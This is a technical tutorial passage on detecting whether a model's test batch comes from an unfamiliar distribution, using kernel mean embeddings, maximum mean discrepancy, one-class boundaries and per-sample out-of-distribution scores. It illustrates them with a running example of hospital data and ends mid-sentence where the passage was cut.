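# Testing whether a model's test data come from an unfamiliar distribution: kernel mean embeddings and one-class boundaries

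## The question, the sampling model and the basic tools

Group anomaly detection is a branch of machine learning that looks for datasets that are unusual compared with other datasets, even when no single item in them is. It can be used to check the data that reach a model after training. In flow cytometry, for example, a laboratory records several physical and chemical attributes of each cell in a patient's blood sample, so each patient contributes one dataset with a row of numbers for each cell. Before diagnosing leukaemia, a pathologist has to pick out the lymphocytes, and does so by drawing lines and polygons by hand on a series of scatter plots. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) aimed to train a classifier, a program that labels each cell as wanted or unwanted, on the records of past patients and use it on the next patient,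 whose cells nobody has labelled.

The cells of any two patients follow different distributions, for biological and technical reasons. The classifier depends on trends that hold across patients: for almost every cell type of interest, most attributes are typically high or typically low. The next blood sample may come from a patient with a disease absent from the records, or from a clinic that prepares its samples differently. Each cell may then fall well within the range of values the laboratory has seen before, even though the proportions of the cells, or the correlations between attributes, are new. A hospital has the same problem when it buys a diagnostic model trained on patients from several other hospitals. Both the laboratory and the hospital need to know whether the new data come from the same kind of distribution as the training data. One way to find out is to turn each dataset into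 a single point in a suitable space, fit a boundary around the points of the training datasets, and raise an alarm when the point of the new dataset falls outside.

### Two levels of sampling

"Of the kind" needs a definition, and a model with two levels of sampling supplies one. At the upper level stands a meta-distribution $\mathscr{P}$, a distribution whose draws are themselves distributions. It yields the M training distributions $P_1, \dots, P_M$, for instance one per hospital. At the lower level each training distribution yields samples, for instance that hospital's patients:

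$$P_1, \dots, P_M \overset{\text{i.i.d.}}{\sim} \mathscr{P}, \qquad x^{(i)}_1, \dots, x^{(i)}_{n_i} \overset{\text{i.i.d.}}{\sim} P_i ,$$

where "i.i.d." means independent draws from the same distribution. Blanchard and colleagues credit the model to work that Baxter published in 1997 and 2000 on learning across related tasks. In their version each draw is a joint distribution of inputs and labels, whereas the test for unfamiliar data needs the inputs only. Muandet and Schölkopf (2013), in *One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection*, use the inputs-only version.

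The test batch consists of n new samples from one source. The test assumes that a familiar new distribution is another independent draw from $\mathscr{P}$. This distribution need not match any of the training distributions, and a new hospital's almost never will. A batch is unfamiliar if its distribution was not drawn from $\mathscr{P}$. The distinction matters for the classifier because the error that Blanchard and colleagues want to make small is an average over test distributions drawn from $\mathscr{P}$, so a small value gives no assurance about a patient from an unfamiliar distribution.

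The false-alarm rate is the probability that a batch from a familiar distribution sets off the alarm,

$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid P_{\text{test}} \sim \mathscr{P}),$$

and it runs over both levels, the draw of the hospital and the draw of its patients. It is easy to misread. A rate of 5 per cent does not mean that every familiar hospital sees an alarm on one batch in twenty. When batches are large, it is closer to the truth that one familiar hospital in twenty sets off the alarm nearly every time and the other nineteen almost never do.

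The sampling model has two weaknesses in practice. Five hospitals with 10,000 patients each provide 50,000 samples but only five observations of the meta-distribution, and adding patients from the same hospitals does not increase that number. Independence is also doubtful. Hospitals in the same chain or with the same scanner resemble each other more than independent draws would, so a boundary around them will probably be too tight to include an ordinary hospital outside the chain.

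For example, suppose each sample is a single number, such as a standardised blood measurement, and let N(m, v) be the Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean m and variance v. The meta-distribution yields distributions N(m, 1), with m uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. Five training hospitals have means −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. A sixth hospital sends a batch from N(0, 0.25), which has a standard deviation of 0.5. About 95 per cent of its values lie between −1 and 1, as do most values from each training hospital. Neither the individual values nor their average looks odd, but the sixth hospital is unfamiliar because this meta-distribution never yields a variance of 0.25.

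### From samples to points

The passage from a dataset to a point starts with a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two samples are. It has to be symmetric and positive semi-definite. To check the second property, put the similarities of any n samples into a table K, with the similarity of samples i and j in row i and column j. Every vector a of n real numbers must then satisfy

$$a^{\top} K a \ge 0 ,$$

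where the left side multiplies each entry of K by the numbers in a for its row and its column, then adds up the results.

The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x, y) = \exp(-\lVert x - y\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where the bandwidth σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, as in the example, similarity is 1 for equal values, 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3.

A kernel of this sort always comes with a feature map φ, which sends each sample to a vector in such a way that the kernel is an inner product:

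$$k(x, y) = \langle \varphi(x), \varphi(y) \rangle .$$

*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that can be checked by hand. For samples with two coordinates, the map $\varphi(x) = (x_1^2,\, x_2^2,\, \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2)$ corresponds to the kernel $\langle x, y\rangle^2$. One can therefore compute the inner product of $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(y)$ by squaring $\langle x, y\rangle$, without constructing the feature vectors. This shortcut is especially useful with the Gaussian kernel, whose feature vectors have infinitely many coordinates.

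One feature map serves for every kernel: $\varphi(x) = k(x, \cdot)$, the function that gives the similarity of x to every other point. For the Gaussian kernel it is a bell-shaped bump centred on x. Weighted sums of such functions, together with their limits, make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), written $\mathcal{H}$. It is a space of functions with an inner product, and in it

$$f(x) = \langle f, k(x, \cdot) \rangle \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{H},$$

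so that an inner product with the bump at x "reproduces" the value of f at x. Aronszajn proved in 1950 that each kernel has exactly one such space.

The kernel mean embedding of a distribution P is the average of these functions over P, and the average over a dataset estimates it:

$$\mu_P = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P}\,[k(X, \cdot)] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x_i, \cdot) .$$

The value of $\mu_P$ at any location t is the average similarity between t and the samples of P. A hospital's patient data thus become a single function, which is one point in $\mathcal{H}$, whether the hospital has fifty patients or ten thousand.

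How much of the distribution survives depends on the kernel. The linear kernel k(x, y) = xy keeps only the mean. Under it N(0, 1) and N(0, 0.25) land on the same point, and the sixth hospital would pass unnoticed. The kernel (xy + 1)² keeps the mean and the second moment, so it separates these two distributions but confuses others that differ only in, say, their skew. A kernel is characteristic if it never confuses any:

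$$\mu_P = \mu_Q \iff P = Q .$$

The Gaussian kernel and the Laplace kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert_1/\sigma)$, both have this property. However, the guarantee applies to exact embeddings, and different distributions can have embeddings too close to distinguish using a finite batch.

The distance between two embeddings is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square needs nothing but average values of the kernel:

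$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X, X') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X, Y) + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y, Y'),$$

where X and X' are independent draws from P, and Y and Y' are independent draws from Q. The name comes from an equivalent definition: among all functions in $\mathcal{H}$ with norm at most 1, take the one whose mean differs most between P and Q, and the MMD is that difference. For Gaussian distributions and a Gaussian kernel the averages have a closed form. Between N(0, 1) and the sixth hospital's N(0, 0.25) they give 0.57735 − 1.33333 + 0.81650 = 0.06052, and hence an MMD of 0.246. The table sets this beside distances to distributions that the meta-distribution does yield.

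| Distribution | What it is in the example | MMD from N(0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| N(0.2, 1) | training hospital | 0.088 |
| N(0.4, 1) | outermost training hospital | 0.174 |
| N(0.5, 1) | most extreme familiar hospital | 0.217 |
| N(0, 0.25) | sixth hospital, unfamiliar | 0.246 |

The sixth hospital is therefore farther from the middle hospital than any familiar hospital can be, although it has the same mean as the middle hospital. The margin is small, and these distances are between exact embeddings. An embedding estimated from a small batch varies around the true one, so its distance can fall on either side of the limit for familiar hospitals.

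### What it means to estimate a support

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where its probability lies. To estimate it is to find a small region that holds most of the probability, using only examples from the distribution itself. There are no counterexamples to learn from, since nobody can collect a fair sample of all the hospitals unlike any seen so far. Muandet and Schölkopf state the task for distributions. Among the candidate regions C, with size λ(C), they look for the one that attains

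$$\min_{C}\ \lambda(C) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathscr{P}(C) \ge \beta ,$$

where β is the share of the meta-distribution's probability that the region must hold. Both conditions are necessary. Without a penalty on size the whole space would do, and no batch could ever cause an alarm. Without the condition on probability the region could shrink to nothing. A β below 1 lets the region leave out a few outlying hospitals that would otherwise stretch it a long way.

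Muandet and Schölkopf take λ in this definition to be ordinary volume. This is best read as a guiding idea, because an infinite-dimensional space has no ordinary volume. In practice, they map the distributions into the RKHS, consider only half-spaces as regions (everything on one side of a flat boundary), and choose among these with a penalty that keeps the function describing the region smooth.

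If embeddings were known exactly, the false-alarm rate would be 1 − $\mathscr{P}$(C), the share of familiar distributions outside the region. In the example, a ball of radius 0.196 around the point of N(0, 1) contains every N(m, 1) with m between −0.45 and 0.45. It holds 90 per cent of the meta-distribution, so its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, and it excludes the sixth hospital. In practice, however, the meta-distribution is unknown. With only the five training hospitals, a cautious analyst might draw the ball just wide enough to reach the outermost two, at radius 0.174. That ball contains all the training data, but its false-alarm rate is one in five. A boundary that fits the training distributions perfectly can therefore have a high false-alarm rate, and reducing it requires data from more hospitals.

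### Where the method comes from

The method combines two lines of work, one-class boundaries and kernel mean embeddings. In 2001 Schölkopf and others published the one-class support vector machine, which maps single samples into an RKHS and separates them from the origin with a flat boundary. Tax and Duin's support vector data description (2004, after a first version in 1999) instead encloses the samples in the smallest possible sphere. The two solutions are closely connected for single samples when the kernel depends only on x − y, as the Gaussian does. Muandet and colleagues trace the embedding of distributions to a book by Berlinet and Thomas-Agnan (2004) and a paper by Smola and others (2007), and characteristic kernels to Fukumizu and others (2004). In 2013 Muandet and Schölkopf replaced the single samples in the one-class support vector machine with mean embeddings of whole datasets,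 and called the result the one-class support measure machine (OCSMM). They took the name "group anomaly detection" from papers of 2011 by Póczos, Xiong and others. They wanted to find odd groups within a collection, such as clusters of galaxies or sets of particle collisions, but the fitted boundary applies equally to a batch that arrives later. *From Points to Probability Measures* (Muandet, 2015) presents group anomaly detection and domain generalization (prediction for a new, unlabelled source, as in the flow-cytometry case) as two examples of learning from distributions. In the same year Guevara and others extended the enclosing sphere to distributions.

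### The procedure in order

1. Decide what counts as one source (a patient, a hospital, a city) and whether the concern is with the batch as a whole or with single samples in it.
2. Collect one dataset from each training distribution, choose a kernel, and represent each dataset by its mean embedding.
3. Fit a one-class boundary around the M embeddings. A setting called nu, between 0 and 1, caps the fraction of training distributions that may fall outside it.
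4. Set the alarm threshold for the batch size that the test will meet in use and for a false-alarm rate that its users can live with.
5. Embed the test batch with the same kernel and raise an alarm if its point falls outside the boundary.
6. After an alarm, look for what has changed in the data and whether the change affects the model's predictions.

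## When to test the dataset instead of its samples

A hospital with a new diagnostic model first has to decide what to check. It may want to stop a strange scan before the model labels it, find out whether this month's patients differ from last month's, or find out whether its patients as a group resemble those of the hospitals in the training data. These checks need different procedures, and a procedure that suits one can give misleading results for another.

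| Procedure | Question | Data needed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-sample detector | Is this input unusual? | a trained model or one pool of familiar samples | a score for each input |
| Two-sample test | Do two datasets come from exactly the same distribution? | a reference sample and a test batch | one p-value for the pair |
| One-class test over training distributions | Could this batch come from another draw of the meta-distribution? | datasets from many sources, kept apart by source, and a test batch from a single source | an alarm or no alarm for the whole batch |

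The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both datasets came from the same distribution.

### How per-sample detectors score an input

Most deep learning research on unfamiliar data is called out-of-distribution detection and deals with single inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and describes a large group of "post-hoc" methods, which add a score to a trained classifier without changing it. These methods score each sample independently of the rest of the batch.

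A neural classifier works in two stages. It turns an input x into a feature vector h(x), the list of numbers in its last layer before the output, and then turns h(x) into one raw score $f_c(x)$, called a logit, for each class c. The energy score uses the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)/T},$$

where the temperature T is usually 1. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give an energy of −5.02, whereas logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 give −1.68. According to *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), the energy of a well-calibrated classifier is lower for familiar inputs, so the detector flags an input when its energy is high.

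Other detectors measure distances between feature vectors. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from h(x) to the nearest class centre,

$$D(x) = \min_c\ (h(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x) - \mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class c in the training data and Σ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. Dividing by Σ makes a deviation count for less in directions where familiar features vary widely. The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes and simply takes the distance from h(x) to the k-th closest training sample. All three scores remain in use. *MM++* (2026), which proposes a Mahalanobis distance over several layers of the network at once, evaluates them alongside its own method.

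No single score is best in every case. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on image classifiers. On convolutional networks, the energy and the largest logit did best when the unfamiliar images resembled the training classes, and scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images grew more distant. On fine-tuned vision transformers, a newer type of network, most of the leading scores measured how much of a feature vector is lost when it is compressed and reconstructed. The user therefore has to choose a detector without knowing which shift will occur. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could predict a good shortlist from the geometry of the trained network alone, but the predictions transferred only between closely related convolutional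 networks.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that distance scores test whether an input's features are far from the training features, and logit scores test whether the classifier is unsure of the label, but neither tests whether the input comes from a different distribution. They trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The network had never needed features that separate dogs from cats, and the two overlapped in its feature space. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, meaning it ranked a random dog image as more unusual than a random image from the training classes 53.7 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

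### Ordinary samples in an unfamiliar batch

A per-sample detector can fail on a batch even when it classifies every sample correctly. Suppose familiar data follow N(0, 1) and the test batch comes from the sixth hospital, with its standard deviation of 0.5. A natural rule flags any value x with |x| above 1.96, which includes 5 per cent of familiar samples. In the sixth hospital's batch, that limit is 3.92 standard deviations from the mean, and only about one sample in 11,000 exceeds it.

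By this rule, the changed batch looks safer than a normal one. Lowering the limit does not help, because a limit of 1 flags 32 per cent of familiar samples but only 4.6 per cent of the batch. The Mahalanobis score gives the same result, since with one class and one feature it equals x². The nearest-neighbour score does too, because the batch falls where the training samples are densest, so each value has close neighbours.

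Only the spread has changed, and spread is a property of a set of samples. The change can still affect the diagnostic model's results. For instance, a new machine might compress the measurements so that sick patients no longer reach the values at which the model classifies them as sick.

### Comparing the batch with one reference sample

A two-sample test looks at the whole batch. The MMD version, which Gretton and others published in 2012, uses the distance between mean embeddings. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be a reference sample and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the test batch. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard estimate for samples of unequal size:

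$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j).$$

The estimate is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the batch, minus twice the average similarity between them. The first two averages leave out each point's similarity to itself, which would inflate them. If the distributions are equal, the estimate averages zero and is often slightly negative.

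The test then needs a way to tell how large a value chance alone can produce. Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *CADet*, use random shuffling, a common method:

1. Compute the estimate for the two real samples, here of equal size.
2. Mix the samples together, split the mixture at random into two halves, and compute the estimate again.
3. Repeat the second step many times, for instance 500.
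4. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.
5. Reject equality if the p-value falls below a chosen level such as 0.05.

If the distributions are equal, the real split is like any random split, so its rank among the shuffled values is random. Adding 1 counts the real split as one of the possible splits. Without it, the test could return a p-value of exactly zero, which 500 shuffles cannot justify.

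The sixth hospital is an easy case for this test. When two sets of 100 samples are both drawn from N(0, 1), the estimates of squared MMD scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.008. The sixth hospital's squared MMD is 0.0605, nearly eight times that standard deviation.

### Why equality is too strict a standard

The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is that the two distributions are exactly equal, which is never true of hospital data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also defines "no shift" as equality between the training and test distributions.

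Suppose that hospital means vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while patients within each hospital vary around its mean with a standard deviation of 1. A new hospital has a mean of 0.1. The reference sample comes from a hospital with a mean of 0, and each hospital supplies 10,000 patients. For a simple comparison of means,

$$z = \frac{0.1 - 0}{\sqrt{1/10{,}000 + 1/10{,}000}} \approx 7.1,$$

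and anything beyond 1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The test rejects equality overwhelmingly, although the new hospital is only one standard deviation from the average hospital and about a third of all hospitals are farther away. The MMD test is no more lenient. The squared MMD is only 0.0019, but with samples of this size the scatter under equality is about 0.00008.

The rejection is correct, because the two distributions do differ, but more data make the test less useful for detecting unfamiliar hospitals. If the reference hospital stays at 0 and new hospitals come from the familiar range, a comparison of means at the 5 per cent level rejects 11 per cent of them with 100 patients from each hospital, 42 per cent with 1,000, 78 per cent with 10,000 and 93 per cent with 100,000. The 5 per cent level accounts for chance variation in which patients are sampled, but not for variation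 between hospitals.

Comparing the new hospital with each training hospital in turn can still reject a familiar hospital. In the running example, a new hospital with a mean of 0.1 lies midway between the training hospitals at 0 and 0.2 and is as familiar as a hospital can be. But with 10,000 patients each, it differs from both neighbours by z = 7.1 and from the other three by more, so all five tests reject it. Merging the training data into one reference sample does not help, because a mixture of hospitals is not the distribution of any particular hospital.

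Guille-Escuret and colleagues ran the MMD test on two real datasets. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs, and CIFAR-10.1 is a later collection that other researchers assembled to replicate CIFAR-10's test set. The test compared repeated draws from the two, using features from a network trained without labels. At the 5 per cent level, it rejected equality in about 15 per cent of runs with 50 images per side, 70 per cent with 200, and every run with 1,000. Even a careful replication fails the test once the samples are large enough. The difference probably mattered here, because classifiers had consistently been less accurate on the new images. The hospital with a mean of 0.1 may pose no problem, but its p-value would be just as small.

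The one-class test replaces the standard of equality with the variation among the training distributions. In the example with hospital means, this amounts to adding the variance between hospitals to the denominator:

$$z = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2 + 1/10{,}000}} \approx 1.0 .$$

As the number of patients grows, this value approaches 1. The full method works similarly but uses mean embeddings instead of means, so it can also detect changes in spread or shape.

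This comparison requires enough hospitals to show how much hospitals vary. If their means follow a Gaussian distribution with known centre and spread, 95 per cent of new hospitals fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. If the centre and spread are estimated from 20 hospitals, the range must extend to 2.1 estimated standard deviations on either side to keep the same coverage. It must extend to 3.0 with five hospitals and 5.0 with three, which is so wide that most unfamiliar hospitals would fall inside it.

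The batch must also come from one source. Guille-Escuret and colleagues call requiring several samples from the same distribution impractical for real-world use, and develop a detector for single inputs. Their objection is fair for a public website, where every image may come from a different user, but weaker for hospitals and cities, where the source of a batch is usually on record.

### Pooling per-sample scores

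An intermediate option is to score every sample separately and then test the scores as a group, most simply by counting flags. In a batch of 100 familiar samples, the 1.96 rule flags five on average and has only a 0.6 per cent chance of flagging none. For the sixth hospital, that chance is 99 per cent. The absence of flags is therefore strong evidence of a change, but an analyst will detect the change only by looking for too few flags as well as too many.

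Pooling can also make a weak detector useful. If the scores in the dog experiment were Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.537 would mean that the average dog and the average familiar image differed by 0.13 standard deviations. That difference is too small to be useful for a single image, but the average score of 1,000 dogs would be about four standard errors from the familiar average. Pooling also makes harmless differences easier to detect, so pooled scores need to be compared with other familiar sources as much as raw data do.

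A test on per-sample scores can't use information that the scores discard. Suppose a data-entry fault strips the minus sign from every negative value in a batch from N(0, 1). The mean rises from 0 to about 0.8, but every x² stays the same. No test on those scores can detect the fault, however large the batch, whereas the MMD with a Gaussian kernel can. One form of the one-class boundary has a similar limitation because it only averages per-sample scores.

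Lu and colleagues describe another group of methods that use unlabelled test data, either a small batch or the complete test set, to improve detection. These methods share information between samples, but they still aim to pick out individual unfamiliar inputs and do not test whether the batch as a whole is familiar.

### The typicality test

A generative model learns a probability density p(x) for its training data, but it can assign high density to unfamiliar inputs. *Glow*, a generative model of images, gives higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to its own training data when trained on CIFAR-10, which contains images of things such as frogs, ships and trucks. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the cause lies in the geometry of many dimensions. A Gaussian distribution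 with standard deviation 1 in each of d dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but a point there would be a very unusual sample because nearly all samples lie about √d away. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is about 55.

They therefore test whether the density of a batch is typical, and treat a value that is too high as a warning just like one that is too low. For a batch of n samples the statistic is

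$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left|\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(x_i) \;-\; \hat{H} \,\right| ,$$

where Ĥ is the average of −log p(x) over the training data and estimates the entropy of the model. To set the threshold, they draw many batches of size n, with replacement, from familiar data that they kept out of training. They compute the statistic for each batch and take a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile.

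In the running example, −log p(x) is 0.919 + x²/2. It averages 1.419 over N(0, 1) and 1.044 over the sixth hospital's data, so the statistic for a large batch from that hospital is close to 0.375. The average over a familiar batch of 100 samples has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the test will almost always detect the sixth hospital at that batch size. It will miss the batch without minus signs, because the density of N(0, 1) is the same at x and −x.

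In experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, the typicality test worked well in some cases and failed in others. With *Glow* trained on greyscale images of clothing, the test flagged 14 per cent of batches of two handwritten digits and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 2 per cent of familiar batches. With *PixelCNN*, another generative model trained on the same clothing, it flagged only 1 per cent of batches of letters, even with 25 letters in a batch. The model's densities for letters and clothing overlapped almost perfectly. An MMD test that used the images as well as the model flagged every batch of ten letters. But the typicality test did better on digits under *PixelCNN*, flagging every batch of ten, while the MMD test flagged 27 per cent.

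Simpler ways of pooling the densities did about as well as the typicality test. Nalisnick and colleagues trained *Glow* on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested it on batches of 25 images from CIFAR-10. The typicality test flagged 74 per cent of the batches and a t-test on the log-densities flagged 72 per cent. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of log-densities instead of their average, flagged 89 per cent. Much of the tests' power seems to come from pooling. In the worst case, a *Glow* model trained on faces, the unfamiliar photographs had an average density closer to the training average than new faces did, so no threshold could have separated them.

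Nalisnick and colleagues assumed access to only one training dataset, so their threshold accounts for variation among samples but not among hospitals. The threshold also narrows as the batch grows. A large batch from a familiar hospital can therefore be flagged as unfamiliar, for the same reason as in a two-sample test.

### Choosing a procedure

The choice between testing a dataset and testing its samples depends on whether someone has to act on each input or on the whole batch, and on how many sources the training data contain. A hospital can also do both, for instance by running a per-sample detector on every scan and a one-class test on each month's patients.

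| Situation | Procedure | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input at a time | Per-sample detector | A decision is due before a batch exists | Misses changes in spread or proportions when each sample looks ordinary |
| A batch, and one training source | Two-sample test, or a typicality test if a good generative model is available | One source gives no information about how sources vary | Rejects harmless differences when samples are large |
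| A batch from one source, and many training sources | One-class test over the training distributions | The variation among sources becomes the standard of comparison | With only a few sources the boundary is unreliable |
| Rare bad inputs in a good batch | Per-sample detector, with a review of the most extreme scores | An average over the batch dilutes a few outliers | Misses bad inputs that look ordinary |

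## Representing each dataset by a kernel mean embedding

To test whole datasets, an analyst first has to turn each one into a point. This means choosing what counts as one dataset, which features of each sample to embed, which kernel and bandwidth to use, and how to compute the point. The choices have to be the same for the training datasets and the test batch, or their points won't be comparable.

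### What counts as one dataset

An alarm concerns a hospital if each dataset holds one hospital's patients, or a single patient if each dataset holds one patient's measurements. *Learning to Embed Distributions via Maximum Kernel Entropy* (Kachaiev and Recanatesi, 2024) gives the example of a patient with several blood measurements, treated as one data point consisting of a distribution of values. *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification* (Fiedler, 2026) describes the same arrangement for a classifier that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from electrocardiogram recordings.

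Splitting a year of records from each of five hospitals by month gives 60 datasets, but they still come from only five hospitals. A boundary around the 60 points mostly reflects how much a hospital varies from month to month, so an ordinary new hospital may fall outside it. The training datasets should also cover the same kind of period as the test batch. A batch from January alone may look unfamiliar beside full-year datasets because more patients have influenza in winter.

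### Which features to embed

Raw inputs work well when each sample has a few meaningful columns, such as laboratory values or the attributes of a blood cell. The Gaussian kernel depends on distances, so a column measured in small units can outweigh all the others. Dividing each column by its standard deviation in the pooled training data prevents this. Dividing by each dataset's own standard deviation instead would turn the sixth hospital's N(0, 0.25) into N(0, 1) and erase the change that makes it unfamiliar.

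Distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of how much images differ in content, because shifting an image by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values. The usual alternative is to compare feature vectors h(x) from a neural network. If that network is the diagnostic model itself, its predictions depend on the input only through h(x), so any change in the distribution of its predictions implies a change in the distribution of h(x).

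The model's outputs are the most compact option, but they discard the most information. If the diagnostic model outputs only whether a measurement exceeds 0, the output is "yes" for half the patients in both the middle hospital and the sixth, so no kernel can distinguish the two hospitals from these outputs.

### Inner products between datasets

The boundary needs only the inner products between embeddings. For a dataset $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from P and a dataset $y_1, \dots, y_m$ from Q, the inner product of the two empirical embeddings is the average of the kernel over all cross-pairs:

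$$\langle \hat\mu_P, \hat\mu_Q \rangle = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x_i, y_j).$$

Expanding the inner product of two averages gives the formula. If one hospital has the values 0 and 1 and another has the values 0, 1 and 2, there are six pairs of values, and their similarities average 0.659 at bandwidth 1.

For Gaussian distributions and a Gaussian kernel, the exact inner product has a closed form, which Muandet and Schölkopf give for any number of dimensions. If P is N(m₁, v₁) and Q is N(m₂, v₂), the difference between a sample from P and a sample from Q follows N(m₁ − m₂, v₁ + v₂). Averaging the kernel over this difference gives

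$$\langle \mu_P, \mu_Q \rangle = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + v_1 + v_2}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(m_1 - m_2)^2}{2(\sigma^2 + v_1 + v_2)}\right).$$

With σ = 1, the embedding of the middle hospital's distribution, N(0, 1), has an inner product with itself of 1/√3 = 0.577. For the sixth hospital's N(0, 0.25), this value is 1/√1.5 = 0.816, and the inner product between the two embeddings is 1/√2.25 = 0.667. These values give a squared MMD of 0.0605 between the two hospitals. An embedding's inner product with itself, its squared norm, is the average similarity between two random samples from the distribution. It is higher for the sixth hospital because its patients are more alike.

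Muandet and Schölkopf also suggest using the closed form for measurements with known uncertainty. If a laboratory reports values with error margins, each one can enter the calculation as a small Gaussian distribution instead of a point.

### Sampling error

An empirical embedding differs from the true one because a dataset contains only some of the patients it might have contained. Each sample's image φ(xᵢ) deviates from μ by a vector that averages zero. The samples are independent, so the products between different deviations average zero too, and only n equal terms remain:

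$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\mu - \mu \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varphi(X) - \mu \rVert^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X) - \lVert \mu \rVert^2}{n} = \frac{1 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2}{n}.$$

The last step uses k(x, x) = 1, which holds for the Gaussian kernel. For N(0, 1) at bandwidth 1, the expected squared error is 0.423/n. The estimated embedding is therefore about 0.065 from the true one for a batch of 100 patients and about 0.021 for a batch of 1,000. By comparison, the MMD between the middle hospital and the sixth is 0.246.

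The error is never more than 1/n, however many features each sample has. Muandet and colleagues also give a bound on the distance that holds with a chosen probability. For 1,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence, this bound is 0.141, about seven times the typical error, so the exact formula is more useful for planning. No estimator can improve on the rate 1/√n in the worst case, but shrinking the embedding slightly towards a fixed point can reduce the error in small datasets. In the running example, with ten samples from N(0, 1), the best possible shrinkage towards the origin lowers the expected squared error by only about 7 per cent.

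The formula assumes independent samples, and medical records often contain many rows per patient. Suppose a dataset has N patients with r rows each, and let $\mu_j$ be the embedding of patient j's own distribution. The error then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\mu - \mu \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mu_j - \mu \rVert^2 + \frac{1 - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mu_j \rVert^2}{r}\right).$$

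Adding more rows per patient reduces only the second part. For example, let patients' averages follow N(0, 0.8) and let each patient's rows vary around that patient's average with variance 0.2, so all rows together follow N(0, 1). A dataset with 100 patients and 50 rows each has 5,000 rows, but its embedding is only as accurate as one from 156 independent rows.

### The diagonal terms

The estimated squared norm of an embedding is too high on average. When both datasets in the cross-pair formula are the same, n of the n² pairs match a sample with itself. These pairs lie on the diagonal of the table of similarities, and each contributes exactly 1, whatever the distribution. The expected value of the estimate is therefore

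$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\mu \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\lVert \mu \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \frac{1 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2}{n},$$

so the upward bias equals the sampling error. With ten samples from N(0, 1), the estimate averages 0.620 instead of 0.577. Squared distances inherit the bias from both datasets. Two batches of 14 patients each from the middle hospital have an average estimated squared MMD of 0.060, as if one of them came from the sixth hospital.

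Leaving out the diagonal, as the standard MMD estimate does, removes the bias. Inner products between different datasets need no correction because the datasets share no samples.

Correcting the bias by dropping the diagonal terms can cause trouble when fitting the boundary. The table of inner products may no longer be positive semi-definite, in which case it doesn't describe any real set of points and the fitting procedure may not have a proper solution. One workable compromise is to keep the diagonal terms for the fit and drop them when reporting distances, using datasets of equal size so that the bias in the fit is similar for all of them. Equal size matters for the test batch too, because the alarm threshold depends on the batch size.

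### Which kernel

The Gaussian kernel is the default for numerical data. *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (2026) recommends it in general and reports that bounded kernels usually performed better than unbounded ones, such as the linear kernel, because unbounded kernels often needed large samples before their false-alarm rates were reliable. A bounded kernel also limits the effect of data errors. In a dataset of 100 patients, a value mistyped as 1,000 raises the mean by about 10 and dominates a linear embedding, but under a Gaussian kernel one patient never has more than a hundredth of the weight.

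Analysts who care most about changes in the mean can combine the two kernels, as the same paper suggests:

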